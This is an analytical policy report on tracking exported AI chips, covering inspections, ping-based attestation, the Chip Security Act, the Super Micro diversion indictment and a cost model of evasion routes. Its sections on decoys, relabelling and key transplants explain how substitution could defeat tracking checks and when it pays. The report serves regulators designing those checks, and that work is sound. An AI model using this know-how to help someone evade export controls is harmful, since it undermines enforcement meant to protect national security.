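# When substitution attacks become the cheapest route around AI chip tracking

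## How AI chips are tracked and what a check proves

AI chips are processors used to train and run large AI models. The most important ones for this report are graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia. Since 2022, the United States has used export controls to limit sales of the most powerful chips to China and certain other countries, to keep adversaries from developing and deploying advanced AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules. It also has to check whether buyers obey them, because a chip that is sold legally can be sent elsewhere soon afterward.

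Diversion is moving a controlled chip to a place or user that its export terms forbid. A tracking regime is the set of rules, records and technical checks that a regulator or seller uses to learn where exported chips are. An evader who expects a check can try a substitution attack, which means arranging for something else to pass the check in place of the diverted chip. Whether this works depends on what the check proves.

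The export controls do not ban all AI chip sales to China. According to *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), a January 2026 BIS rule allows case-by-case licences for sales to China of chips up to the performance of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remain restricted, and McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, expects Congress to write that restriction into law for at least 18 months. Chips also reach China through smugglers. Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an October 2026 interview with Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), cites one estimate of more than 450,000 advanced chips in 2024 and 2025. That figure is uncertain. Indictments and press investigations have exposed more than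 ten smuggling schemes, but these establish only a minimum, and researchers have to estimate the rest with statistical models.

### From designer to user

A chip can change hands several times before anyone switches it on. Nvidia designs it, and a factory, usually outside the United States, makes it. A server builder such as Super Micro, Dell or Lenovo installs it in a server. A distributor, typically one of a few large firms such as TD Synnex or Ingram Micro, passes the server to a reseller, who sells it to the company that will use it. Resellers are numerous, mostly small, and spread across the world. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) map these channels in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* and note that some customers buy directly from Nvidia or a server builder. Feldgoise told Tavenner that every transaction is an opportunity for smuggling, and that US law enforcement has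 trouble intervening because the goods start out abroad.

US export law still applies to a chip after it is sold abroad, so a foreign reseller who diverts it breaks the law just as an American exporter would. Nvidia and the server builders are liable for a later resale only if they had "knowledge" that the reseller intended to divert the chips. Under BIS guidance, an exporter must ask questions when a transaction raises "red flags" and may not avoid learning relevant facts. But to follow a chip past its first resale, BIS would need to see foreign companies' records and perhaps visit their premises, which Avellar and Grunewald consider impractical without formal cooperation between governments. A buyer refused by the first seller may also still get chips from others. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but McGuire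 recounts that Megaspeed kept receiving AI chips from other Nvidia customers.

BIS's licence applications and export filings give quantities and end users, but they add up shipments over time and do not show which chips are in a given building today. BIS requires inventory logs and twice-yearly reports from one class of buyer, the Data Center Validated End Users, and its general recordkeeping rules do not cover inventories. For everyone else, it relies on trade data, intelligence, industry tips, voluntary disclosures of violations and a limited number of overseas visits. BIS also lacks the resources for the job. The Trump administration has asked Congress for $450 million for the agency in fiscal year 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even this would be enough.

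### Presence, identity and location

Any check on an exported chip shows at least one of three things: whether a chip is present, whether it is the registered chip (the one that the exporter's or regulator's records assign to the owner being checked), and where it is.

A check can establish that a chip is present, where it is, or which chip it is without establishing all three. An inspector who counts forty GPUs in a rack in Kuala Lumpur knows they are there, but cannot tell from the count whether they are the forty that the exporter shipped. When a chip proves its identity over the internet, the regulator knows which chip it is but not where it is. Substitution attacks exploit weak identity checks by putting something other than the registered chip in the right place. Identity binding is whatever makes it hard for any other device to present the original chip's identity. In a physical inspection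 the binding may be no stronger than a sticker, while in a remote check it is a secret key inside the chip.

### Inspection by serial number

The established way to check AI chips is to inspect them on site. Avellar and Grunewald describe a procedure in which the company holding the chips first sends the inspector documents, including the export licence, the end-use statement, a map of the racks, shipping and receiving logs, and an inventory with serial numbers. It also names the staff who will guide the visit. The inspector may come from BIS or from an accredited auditing firm, though no accreditation system exists yet. On site, the inspector compares the number of chips with the number reported to BIS, then reads the serial numbers of a random sample and checks them against the reported ones and the site's own equipment database. The inspector also adds photographs and digital evidence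 to the file.

Inspectors can reduce the work by checking a random sample. If one device in ten at a large site is not the one listed in the inventory, a random sample of 30 has about a 4% chance (0.9 to the power of 30) of missing every false device. This assumes that the inspector recognises a false device on sight, which is the method's weakest point. A matching serial number shows only that a device with the right label was at the address that day, not that the label belongs to the chip. US prosecutors allege in a 2026 indictment that smugglers staged non-working replica servers with relabelled serial numbers for an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to test whether the equipment runs and to examine the labels for tampering.

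An inspection result can also go out of date, because the chips could be moved the next day. BIS could not plausibly afford to visit every site every week.

### Ping-based location verification

The remote alternative measures how long a chip takes to reply to a message. Policy papers call this ping-based or delay-based location verification. It relies on attestation, in which a chip proves its identity using a secret key stored in it. This goes further than the similar check mobile phone networks make when they compare a handset's unique identification number with a list of stolen phones, because the handset only reports its number and doesn't prove that it holds a secret.

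*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes the general design. The regulator or a trusted operator runs landmarks, which are secure servers at known places. In a typical exchange, a landmark sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a clock. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns the signature. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature against the public key on file for that chip. Because the number is new each time, a recording of an old answer is useless. A valid signature identifies the chip, provided that no one else has its key, and the elapsed time limits how far the chip can be from the landmark.

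The bound comes from the speed of light. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, and the message has to go out and come back. If *t* is the round-trip time and *v* the signal speed, the distance *d* between chip and landmark satisfies

*d* ≤ *v* × *t* / 2.

A reply after 10 ms therefore puts the chip at most 200 × 10 / 2 = 1,000 km away. The true distance is normally much shorter, because the chip needs time to compute its signature, cables do not run straight and network equipment adds delay. A very cautious regulator could use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, which raises the limit to 1,500 km.

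If a chip's reply reaches a landmark in Singapore in 10 ms, the chip cannot be in China on either assumption, since the island of Hainan is just under 2,000 km away and the Chinese mainland is further still. The chip could still be in Singapore, Malaysia or much of Indonesia. Replies to several landmarks narrow the area, because the chip must lie inside all the circles. IAPS puts the precision of such methods at anywhere from 10 km to 1,000 km. This is often enough for export control, because the regulator mainly wants to know that the chip is not in a restricted country.

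The reply time gives only a maximum distance. If a reply takes 60 ms, the chip could be up to 6,000 km away, so it could be in China or next door on a slow connection. Owners can also manipulate network delays, so IAPS considers the method hard for most evaders to fool but still vulnerable to technically advanced ones.

A successful ping proves that something holding the registered chip's key was within a certain distance of a landmark at a certain moment. If the key cannot leave the chip, the chip itself was within that distance. The ping does not show who is using the chip or for what. It also works only when the chip is running and connected, and Avellar and Grunewald point out that the method provides little information during shipping and warehousing. A registered chip that has stopped answering, called a silent chip, may be broken, in storage, disconnected or in another country. IAPS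 lists silence among the signs that should prompt an investigation, but the regulator cannot tell from silence alone which of these has happened.

### Which methods qualify, and what they cost

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, assesses whether tracking methods are verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Feldgoise and two colleagues compared physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools and geolocation, which includes pings, satellite positioning (GPS) and inference from nearby networks. Only physical inspections and ping-based verification met all four criteria. Every other method fell short on security, and some also fell short on verifiability or accuracy.

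GPS can place a device to within about three metres, far more accurately than any ping, but IAPS notes that an adversary can fake a GPS position with equipment costing around $200. Video has become weaker evidence because AI can now generate a convincing feed of a server room. Experts disagree somewhat about mail-in checks. Avellar and Grunewald rate random return requests, in which the owner must send in a chip at short notice, as highly effective, whereas CSET excludes mail-in inspections on security grounds.

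CSET prefers a central ping-based system, with inspections to follow up on the leads it produces, partly because pings did better than inspections in CSET's cost simulation. It wants BIS to start flexibly and let companies try their own methods before mandating any. It also wants a single body to be responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after the chip changes hands, and a BIS-certified third party to run the servers.

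In 2024, IAPS estimated that a pure-software system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. In 2026, Avellar and Grunewald still describe a "relatively low cost", since chips already have attestation functions to build on. CSET describes a "feasible but non-trivial cost" and adds that the shortcomings of location verification have had too little attention. CSET's description is the safer guide for the kind of system it recommends, which includes certified operators, reporting servers and inspectors. Even so, the cost is small compared with the value of the trade the system would monitor.

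### The Chip Security Act

As of early December 2026, no US law requires any of these checks for AI chips in general. The main proposal is the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025. Its supporters want to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill that Congress almost always passes. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the NDAA (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). In mid-November, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) described the chip provisions as still under negotiation, with a final text due in December.

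The version of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would have Commerce require, within a year, that every covered chip sent abroad have a mechanism for detecting illegal diversion, "to the maximum extent practicable". *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), which Representative Bill Huizenga offered for the House defence bill in June, keeps the one-year deadline but ties the requirement to what Commerce recommends in a report to Congress. The report would be due after 210 days and a proposed rule after 270. The amendment would thus give Commerce considerable room to decide how strict the mandate is.

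Under the bill's June text, Commerce could accept periodic on-site audits, written assurances from US-headquartered companies that keep continuous control of their chips, or ping-based verification. These methods differ greatly in what they show about a chip's identity, and an exporter might satisfy the law without any chip ever authenticating itself. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, makes the sound practical objection that the bill calls the audits "periodic" and does not require short notice, so an owner could prepare the site in advance.

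Two other provisions in Huizenga's amendment bear directly on substitution. It does not direct Commerce to mandate a location mechanism that needs physical changes to hardware, so the first checks would probably have to rely on the keys and protections already in the chips. Within two years of enactment, Commerce would also have to assess possible improvements and estimate what it would cost an evader to defeat them at scale. Commerce could also keep a register of each chip's location and current user, and could waive the requirements if, among other conditions, they place an undue burden on US competitiveness.

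### The dispute over feasibility

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately responded to the technical proposals with "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. Foster is promoting the bill, so his account alone is weak evidence.

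In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, opt-in software that lets customers monitor their GPUs across data centres. On 30 November 2026 the company said that it would require the software for neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power) outside the United States. It described the tool as a way for customers to verify "the identity and location" of their products for BIS audits. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that location checks are infeasible in principle.

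The complaint that the technology is untested is fairer. Showing that a tool works for customers who want to disclose where their chips are doesn't show that it works against owners who want to hide them, and CSET's own recommendation includes a testing period. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, a criticism from outside the industry, argues that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale and that location means little without context, since a GPU in Singapore might serve an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. The first objection doesn't apply to ping-based verification, which needs only an occasional reply and a rough distance. The second is correct, and better ping timing would not resolve it.

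Coverage, the share of relevant computing power that a tracking regime can monitor, is also still low. Fleet Intelligence runs on just over 100,000 data-centre GPUs, fewer than a quarter of the number that smugglers are thought to have moved into China in 2024 and 2025.

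## Decoys and identity transplants

A substitution attack requires both a diverted chip and a stand-in that takes its place during a check. The attack is meant to deceive whoever carries out the check. The final customer usually knows about the substitution.

A false device is an ordinary counterfeit if no chip has been diverted. Diverting a chip without leaving a stand-in is plain smuggling, which relies on false papers, front companies and transshipment (sending goods through a third country).

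The stand-in can take two forms, which are often combined. A decoy is an object or device that the evader leaves at the declared site to pass for the missing chip. An identity transplant moves the chip's identifier or secret key to another device, which is then identified as that chip. For example, a dummy server with a real server's serial-number sticker is a decoy with a very crude identity transplant. Under a stricter check, the evader has to transfer something harder to move than a sticker.

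### Lifeless replicas

If the inspector only counts machines and reads labels, a box that looks right will pass. The evader needs replica casings, a warehouse, some helpers and enough warning to set up the decoys before the inspector arrives. The serial numbers are easy to get, because the evader took delivery of the real servers with their labels on. None of this requires knowledge of electronics, so a reseller or a front company could do it.

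A replica can fool only an inspector who looks at it without opening it or trying to switch it on. It won't run, and the case contains no working GPUs. The stickers may also show signs of having been peeled off another machine.

### Working but lesser devices

If an inspector wants to see the machines running, the evader must supply hardware that runs, such as an older or cheaper card in the right casing. Avellar and Grunewald describe serial-number swapping, which means removing the identifier from one chip and attaching it to another. The swap requires a competent server technician and costs more than a decoy made of cardboard and sheet metal. The evader can't know which machines the inspector will choose, so they need a working stand-in for nearly every missing chip.

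A lesser device has less memory or runs more slowly than the chip it replaces, so a performance test will usually expose it, provided the inspector controls the test. A model name on the owner's screen is weak evidence because the owner controls the software that displays it.

The evader could avoid this problem by using a chip of the same model as a stand-in, which would pass the performance test. But using one good chip to hide the loss of another makes sense only if the evader can reuse the stand-in, for instance by moving it between sites ahead of the inspectors. Attestation would expose the stand-in because it would sign with its own key. Avellar and Grunewald therefore suggest using serial numbers as a first screen and attestation by a powered-on chip as confirmation, though they acknowledge that this takes more time and resources.

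### Devices that hold the original's key

Any device that holds a chip's secret key can pass attestation as that chip. Signing a short random number takes very little computing power, so a stand-in that only has to answer checks could be far simpler than an AI accelerator. It would also pass ping-based verification, which shows only that the key is near a landmark. If the stand-in is in Malaysia, a landmark in Singapore will receive a prompt, valid reply even if the accelerator is training models in Shanghai.

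The evader would first have to obtain the key, which chip designers try to keep from ever leaving the chip. In Avellar and Grunewald's plan for location checks, the manufacturer gives each chip a unique key and stores it in a trusted platform module (a component that protects secrets) or something similar. The strength of the identity binding depends on how secure that storage is and how carefully the manufacturer handles keys before the chip is sold. The attackers most likely to defeat it are a well-funded hardware laboratory, probably with state backing, and an insider with access to keys at the factory. A broker with a warehouse could not do it alone, but might be able to buy keys from someone who had.

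Even a successful transplant can be detected. If the diverted chip answers a check itself, two devices will be using one identity, perhaps from places too far apart for a single chip. The evader can prevent this by keeping the diverted chip away from the regulator's servers. A visit to the declared site is harder to evade, because the inspector will want to see an accelerator and may test whether it can do an accelerator's work.

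The known US prosecutions give little sign of such attacks. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes front companies, transit countries, labels and packaging in five of them, but does not mention anyone moving a key. Five prosecutions are too few to establish that nobody has done it. They leave out security research and classified investigations, and a successful transplant would be among the frauds least likely to reach court. Evaders have also had little reason to try, since few chips have had to prove their identity so far.

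The three kinds of stand-in become harder to make as the checks become stricter, but one that passes a strict check can still fail an easy one:

| Check | Lifeless replica | Working but lesser device | Device holding the original's key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual count and label reading | Passes | Passes | Passes if it also looks like the original |
| Switching it on | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Performance test | Fails | Usually fails | Fails unless it matches the original |
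| Attestation | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Ping from a landmark | Fails | Fails | Passes, but the location is the stand-in's |

A small device with the right key could pass remote attestation indefinitely even if it looked nothing like a GPU. If the regulator also makes occasional visits, the evader needs a stand-in that holds the key and looks and performs like the original, which removes much of the saving from using a decoy.

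### The Super Micro case

On 19 March 2026, US prosecutors unsealed an indictment that describes the large-scale use of non-working replicas. It charges three people connected to the server builder Super Micro. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded the company and sat on its board, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". The Department of Justice's press release, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, sets out the main allegations.

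Prosecutors say that Liaw and Chang directed executives of a Southeast Asian company, "Company-1", to order servers as if for its own use. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Super Micro typically sent them through its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1. A logistics firm hired by Company-1 then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. Servers worth at least $510 million allegedly took this route between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Company-1 is OBON, a Bangkok firm. According to Bloomberg's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026), the indictment does not name OBON, and US authorities had not publicly accused it of wrongdoing.

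So far the alleged scheme is plain smuggling. But Company-1's purchases had grown so fast that Super Micro's own compliance team audited it and paused shipments in October 2024, then briefly paused them again in April 2025. According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, a summary of the indictment, Liaw and Chang worked to get such holds lifted. Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases that made it look as though Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying.

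The first use of dummies that prosecutors date was in August 2025, when Super Micro's team carried out another audit. The defendants allegedly filled the storage sites with thousands of "non-working, physical replicas" of servers that were already in China. *Supermicro launches internal probe after cofounder’s arrest* (Gerut, 2026), citing the indictment, reports that the work required a team on site, for whom the defendants arranged meals and van transport. EconoTimes reports that the compliance team recorded 2,107 servers.

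That count probably covered only part of what Company-1 had bought. If $2.5 billion had bought only 2,107 servers, each would have cost almost $1.2 million, well above the usual price of a server with eight GPUs of the kinds involved. The number that reached China is also unclear. An FBI official refers to "hundreds" of diverted servers in the Justice Department's release, but to "significant quantities" in *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, the release from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York.

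The Commerce Department planned its own inspection for December. Prosecutors say that Sun and another broker prepared some of the same dummies for it, using a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers and attach them to the dummies and their boxes. They then repacked the dummies in Super Micro's packaging. Surveillance cameras filmed them on 18 December 2025, the day before the inspection, according to EconoTimes. During the inspection, Sun allegedly posed as an assistant from a law firm that represented Company-1 and answered questions.

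### What Sun admitted and Liaw denies

Sun first pleaded not guilty. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), a Reuters report, says he changed his plea on 8 October 2026, while EconoTimes refers to a plea agreement of 12 November. The plea itself must date from October, since the Reuters report appeared on 10 October. The later date may belong to a document in the court file. Sun admitted four counts of conspiracy: to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. The March press release lists only the first three. According to EconoTimes, Sun must provide information and testimony if prosecutors ask for it. The court is due to sentence him on 8 September 2027.

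The plea is strong evidence that a conspiracy existed, but it does not confirm every detail of the indictment or prove what anyone else did. The count of 2,107, the "friendly" auditor and the false leases remain allegations unless Sun's admissions or a trial confirm them.

Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court on 3 May 2027. Chang has not appeared in court, according to *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). Bloomberg reported in May that he had pleaded not guilty, but this is hard to reconcile with the prosecutors' description of him as a fugitive. Super Micro is not a defendant. Its chief executive calls the company a victim of the scheme, and its independent directors have opened an investigation.

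### Which checks the dummies passed

The August audit was a poor test of the replicas. Scannell's *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion* recounts from the indictment that one auditor was away from the site, enjoying entertainment Company-1 had paid for, and that Sun sent this auditor photographs and videos of the staged servers. For that auditor, the dummies only had to look convincing on camera. They passed the count, if the figure of 2,107 is right, but several days after the audit BIS asked for a hold on all shipments to Company-1, and the hold was still in force at the time of the indictment.

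It is less clear whether the dummies passed the December inspection. The Justice Department's release describes the second staging as "an attempt to pass" the inspection and gives no result. Some press accounts treat the Commerce officer as deceived, but the release does not establish that. Sun's alleged false statements to the officer show his intent, but the officer may already have been suspicious.

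Attestation would have exposed the dummies, because a server that does not work cannot sign anything. The inspector would have had to insist on unpacking a server and connecting it to power and a network, which is inconvenient in a warehouse, but one server might have been enough. A large random sample is useful when a few fake devices are hidden among many real ones, but if nearly every server in the room is a dummy, almost any server the inspector picks will reveal the fraud.

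A ping would have been less decisive. The dummies could not have replied, but neither could genuine servers still in their boxes, so silence is informative only when the regulator knows that the chips should be running by now. Servers that left for China in mid-May 2025 would have been silent for seven months by the December inspection, and a company with $2.5 billion of servers and leases on data-centre space has strong reason to switch them on. A rule that each chip must answer within, say, 90 days of delivery would have forced Company-1 to explain itself long before that inspection.

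An unannounced visit in December might have found dummies with the wrong serial numbers, because the alleged relabelling took place only the day before. But it could also have failed, since Company-1 already had replicas from August and could have kept a fully labelled set in place at all times if surprise visits had been frequent. US officials would also have needed access to a private warehouse abroad, though they could have learned something from a refusal.

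Other checks would have taken little effort. Avellar and Grunewald want inspectors to compare the credentials of the people they meet with a list submitted in advance, which might have caught the false law-firm assistant. They also point out that an inspector without exact serial numbers may still notice that a building could not hold the chips supposed to be there. Checking for this would have been a good test of the leases.

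The case is therefore weak evidence that replicas can deceive a careful inspector, but better evidence about when smugglers turn to them. Company-1 had been buying servers for well over a year before the first dated staging of decoys, which allegedly appeared when an audit threatened to cut off its supply. If the indictment is right, the defendants also had a co-founder inside the seller, a compliant auditor and false leases, and an evader without such help would have found the August audit harder to pass.

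### Borderline cases

Some frauds look like substitution attacks without being them, and small changes in the facts can move a case across the line.

Suppose a trader puts the label of an expensive GPU on a cheaper card and sells it to a customer who believes it is genuine. This is ordinary counterfeiting, in which the customer is the victim and no controlled chip has gone missing. But if the label carries the serial number of a real chip that the trader has sent to China, and the customer registers the card under that number, the card stands in for the diverted chip in the registry. That makes it a substitution attack, even though the customer holding the decoy is innocent. A regulator who finds a decoy should therefore not assume that its current owner put it there.

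Relabelling can also disguise real equipment. In a Houston case that EconoTimes describes, prosecutors allege that workers in a US warehouse replaced Nvidia's markings on goods with the name of a nonexistent brand, "SANDKYAN". Nothing took the equipment's place, so under the definition used here this is smuggling rather than substitution. Under a tracking regime, a later check of the site where the chips were supposed to be would reveal that they were missing.

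A second borderline case is a chip that its owner reports as scrapped and then sends to China. If the regulator accepts the report without checking, the owner needs no stand-in. This too is plain smuggling, with a false record of destruction in place of a false shipping document. But if the regulator asks to see the remains, the owner might hand over a dead card with the missing chip's label. That is substitution, and it is unusually easy because nobody expects a scrapped chip to switch on or sign a message. Attestation cannot help, so the inspector again has to examine labels and circuit boards.

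The regulator can limit this by watching how many chips an owner claims to lose. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100 and H100 GPUs at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, a site with 10,000 GPUs would replace about 45 a year. If failures are independent, that number would typically vary by about seven in either direction (the square root of 45). An owner who diverted ten chips and reported them as broken might escape notice, but 200 would stand out. In practice, the regulator would have to allow for more variation, since failure rates at other sites could differ considerably from those at one research centre. Even so, false scrapping is a slow way to move chips in the quantities that the Super Micro indictment describes.

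The last case is a genuine chip that is at the declared site only on the day of the inspection. If it is the registered chip, brought back from wherever it normally runs, there is no substitution. It will pass a count, a performance test, attestation and a ping, because it is the registered chip and it is at the declared site that day. Stronger identity binding would not help. The regulator needs to check more often or give less notice, such as the 24 to 48 hours that Avellar and Grunewald suggest for requests to hand in a chip.

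The owner can instead carry out a substitution attack by borrowing someone else's genuine chip and giving it the missing chip's label. The borrowed chip will run at full speed and may satisfy an inspector who tests its performance, but attestation will reveal its real identity. If the borrowed chip is also in the register, the regulator will learn that its registered owner lent it out and can question that company too.

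## What makes one evasion route cheaper than another

An evader usually wants computing power rather than a particular chip. They can smuggle controlled chips with or without a stand-in, buy older chips that nobody tracks, rent chips abroad over a network, or use accelerators from non-US makers. We can compare these options by route cost, which is what the evader pays per unit of usable computing power, including expected losses from detection.

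### The route-cost formula

For a route that supplies *N* chips, the route cost *c* is

*c* = (*P* + *h* + *F*/*N* + *p* × *L*) / *k*.

*P* is the price of the chip, or the rental charge if the evader rents it. *h* is the cost of handling and concealing each chip, including freight, false papers, middlemen's commissions and any decoy. *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, divides smuggling into procurement, evasion of customs controls, port exit and transshipment, and an evader may have to pay someone at each stage.

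*F* is a fixed cost, which the evader pays once regardless of the number of chips. A front company has a small fixed cost, and a laboratory that can extract secret keys has a very large one. Dividing *F* by the number of chips, *N*, gives the fixed cost per chip.

*p* is the probability of detection and *L* is the loss per chip if it happens. The loss has three main parts:

- **Seizure.** The evader has to replace the chip, but only if the authorities reach it in time. *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for authorising chips over mobile networks, points out that investigators in recent US cases reconstructed the diversion from shipping and payment records months or years later. By then the customer may have had long use of the chips.
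- **Punishment.** BIS can impose civil penalties on foreign companies by itself, but Avellar and Grunewald note that criminal cases against people abroad depend on indictment and extradition. A prison sentence can be converted into money by adding the earnings a person forgoes to the value they place on their freedom. It therefore usually costs a company founder more than a warehouse worker.
- **Loss of future supply.** A seller may refuse further orders, or BIS may issue a denial order. A reseller that expects years of profitable trade could lose more this way than the seized chips were worth, whereas a front company set up for one shipment loses almost nothing.

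Finally, *k* is the computing power delivered relative to a reference chip. If a $20,000 chip does half the reference chip's work, its price counts as $40,000 in the comparison.

The formula assumes that each seizure costs the evader one replacement. Authorities may seize some replacements too, so the formula understates the cost when early seizures are common. It also assumes that the evader cares only about the average loss, not about risk.

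### When a stand-in pays for itself

Substitution is an addition to smuggling, not an alternative to it. The evader still has to buy the chip and get it across a border, and must then pay for the stand-in as well. The stand-in pays only if its extra cost per chip is less than the fall in expected loss that it buys:

*s* + *F*/*N* < (*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *L*.

Here *s* is the stand-in's cost per chip, *F* is any fixed cost of producing stand-ins, *p*₀ is the probability of detection without a stand-in, and *p*₁ is the probability with one. The chip's price and the ordinary cost of smuggling drop out because the evader pays them either way.

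A stand-in can fail this test because the authorities hardly check, so *p*₀ is already low and there is little expected loss to avoid. It can also fail because they check well enough to recognise it, in which case *p*₁ is no lower than *p*₀ and the evader has wasted the money. The test assumes that the loss is the same with or without a stand-in, but using one may increase the loss, since deceiving an inspector can bring further charges.

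### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A chip costs $30,000, smuggling it adds $10,000, a dummy costs $5,000, and detection costs the evader $60,000 per chip. Every route delivers the same chip, so *k* is 1.

| Checks in place | Detection rate | Plain smuggling | Smuggling with a dummy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | $43,000 | At least $45,000 |
| Visual inspection | 30%, or 10% with a dummy | $58,000 | $51,000 |
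| Attested pings with follow-up | 50% | $70,000 | $75,000 |

With no checks, the expected loss is only $3,000, so even a perfect $5,000 dummy costs more than it saves. Under visual inspection, the dummy cuts the expected loss from $18,000 to $6,000, saving $7,000 after its own cost. Inspections still raise the cost of the evader's cheapest option from $43,000 to $51,000, but the increase would be $7,000 larger without dummies. Once chips must attest their identity, the dummy fails the check and only adds to the evader's costs.

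The evader could then consider an identity transplant. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that adversaries with physical access to a chip could potentially extract its key. Suppose that developing a method costs $20 million, that each transplant costs a further $2,000, and that the probability of detection falls to 15%. The cost per chip is then

$30,000 + $10,000 + $2,000 + 0.15 × $60,000 + $20 million/*N* = $51,000 + $20 million/*N*.

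This beats plain smuggling at $70,000 when $20 million/*N* is less than $19,000, which means from about 1,053 chips upward.

Changing two of the inputs shows how differently they affect that threshold:

| Assumption changed | Saving per chip before the fixed cost | Break-even number of chips |
|---|---|---|
| None | $19,000 | 1,053 |
| Each transplant costs $4,000 instead of $2,000 | $17,000 | 1,177 |
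| Detection costs $30,000 instead of $60,000 | $8,500 | 2,353 |
| Detection costs $120,000 instead of $60,000 | $40,000 | 500 |

Doubling the cost of each transplant barely changes the threshold, while halving the loss from detection more than doubles it. Harsher penalties make every route more expensive and also increase the transplant's advantage over plain smuggling. Doubling the loss raises the cost of plain smuggling from $70,000 to $100,000, but raises the transplant's cost, before the fixed share, only from $51,000 to $60,000.

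### Small brokers and state-backed buyers

Fixed costs matter most to an evader who moves few chips. In the example, a broker with 100 chips would pay $251,000 per chip for the transplant route, compared with $70,000 for plain smuggling. A state-backed buyer with 10,000 chips would pay $53,000 per chip for the transplant route.

Moving from visual inspection to attested pings therefore raises the cost of the broker's cheapest option from $51,000 to $70,000, but raises the large buyer's by only $2,000. *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (2009), which presents a mathematical model of computer-network defence, argues that a rational attacker takes the cheapest path, so a defender should raise the cost of that path. A regulator who looked only at how much pings add to the cost of plain smuggling would overestimate their effect on the large buyer.

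*A Graph-Based Stackelberg Security Game for Trustworthy 6G Disaggregated Architecture* (2026) finds a similar split in a model of attacks on mobile networks. Stronger defences drive out attackers whose gains no longer cover their fixed costs, but they also increase a highly capable attacker's potential gain from finding a new way in.

In October 2023, the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS) judged in *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* that independent entrepreneurs were driving chip smuggling more than sophisticated state-backed networks. It expected larger and more organised efforts to follow. In 2025, CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* cited reports of one smuggler handling a $120 million order for servers with 2,400 Nvidia H100s. An order of that size would pass the example's threshold, but it doesn't show whether the smuggler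 could have extracted a single key.

A large budget does not by itself determine which route a buyer will choose, because a state-backed buyer may also have less to lose if caught. Its staff may be beyond the reach of extradition, and *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) observes that the actors most likely to misuse AI chips are the least likely to respond to sanctions and international pressure. A buyer who does not mind being caught has no reason to pay for concealment, except to protect its future supply. If it needs the same reseller next year, it may pay to keep that reseller's record clean.

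The broker's disadvantage would also end if someone sold transplants as a service. In the example, a broker would gain by paying a laboratory up to $19,000 per chip on top of the $2,000 for the transplant. The laboratory could recover its fixed cost from many small customers who could not afford to develop the method themselves.

### Limits on volume

No route offers unlimited computing power at its starting price. Few older chips are for sale, foreign data centres have limited spare capacity, and a small company that suddenly orders thousands of servers attracts attention. An evader who needs a lot of computing power will start with the cheapest route, use it until it runs out or becomes as expensive as the next cheapest, and then switch to that one.

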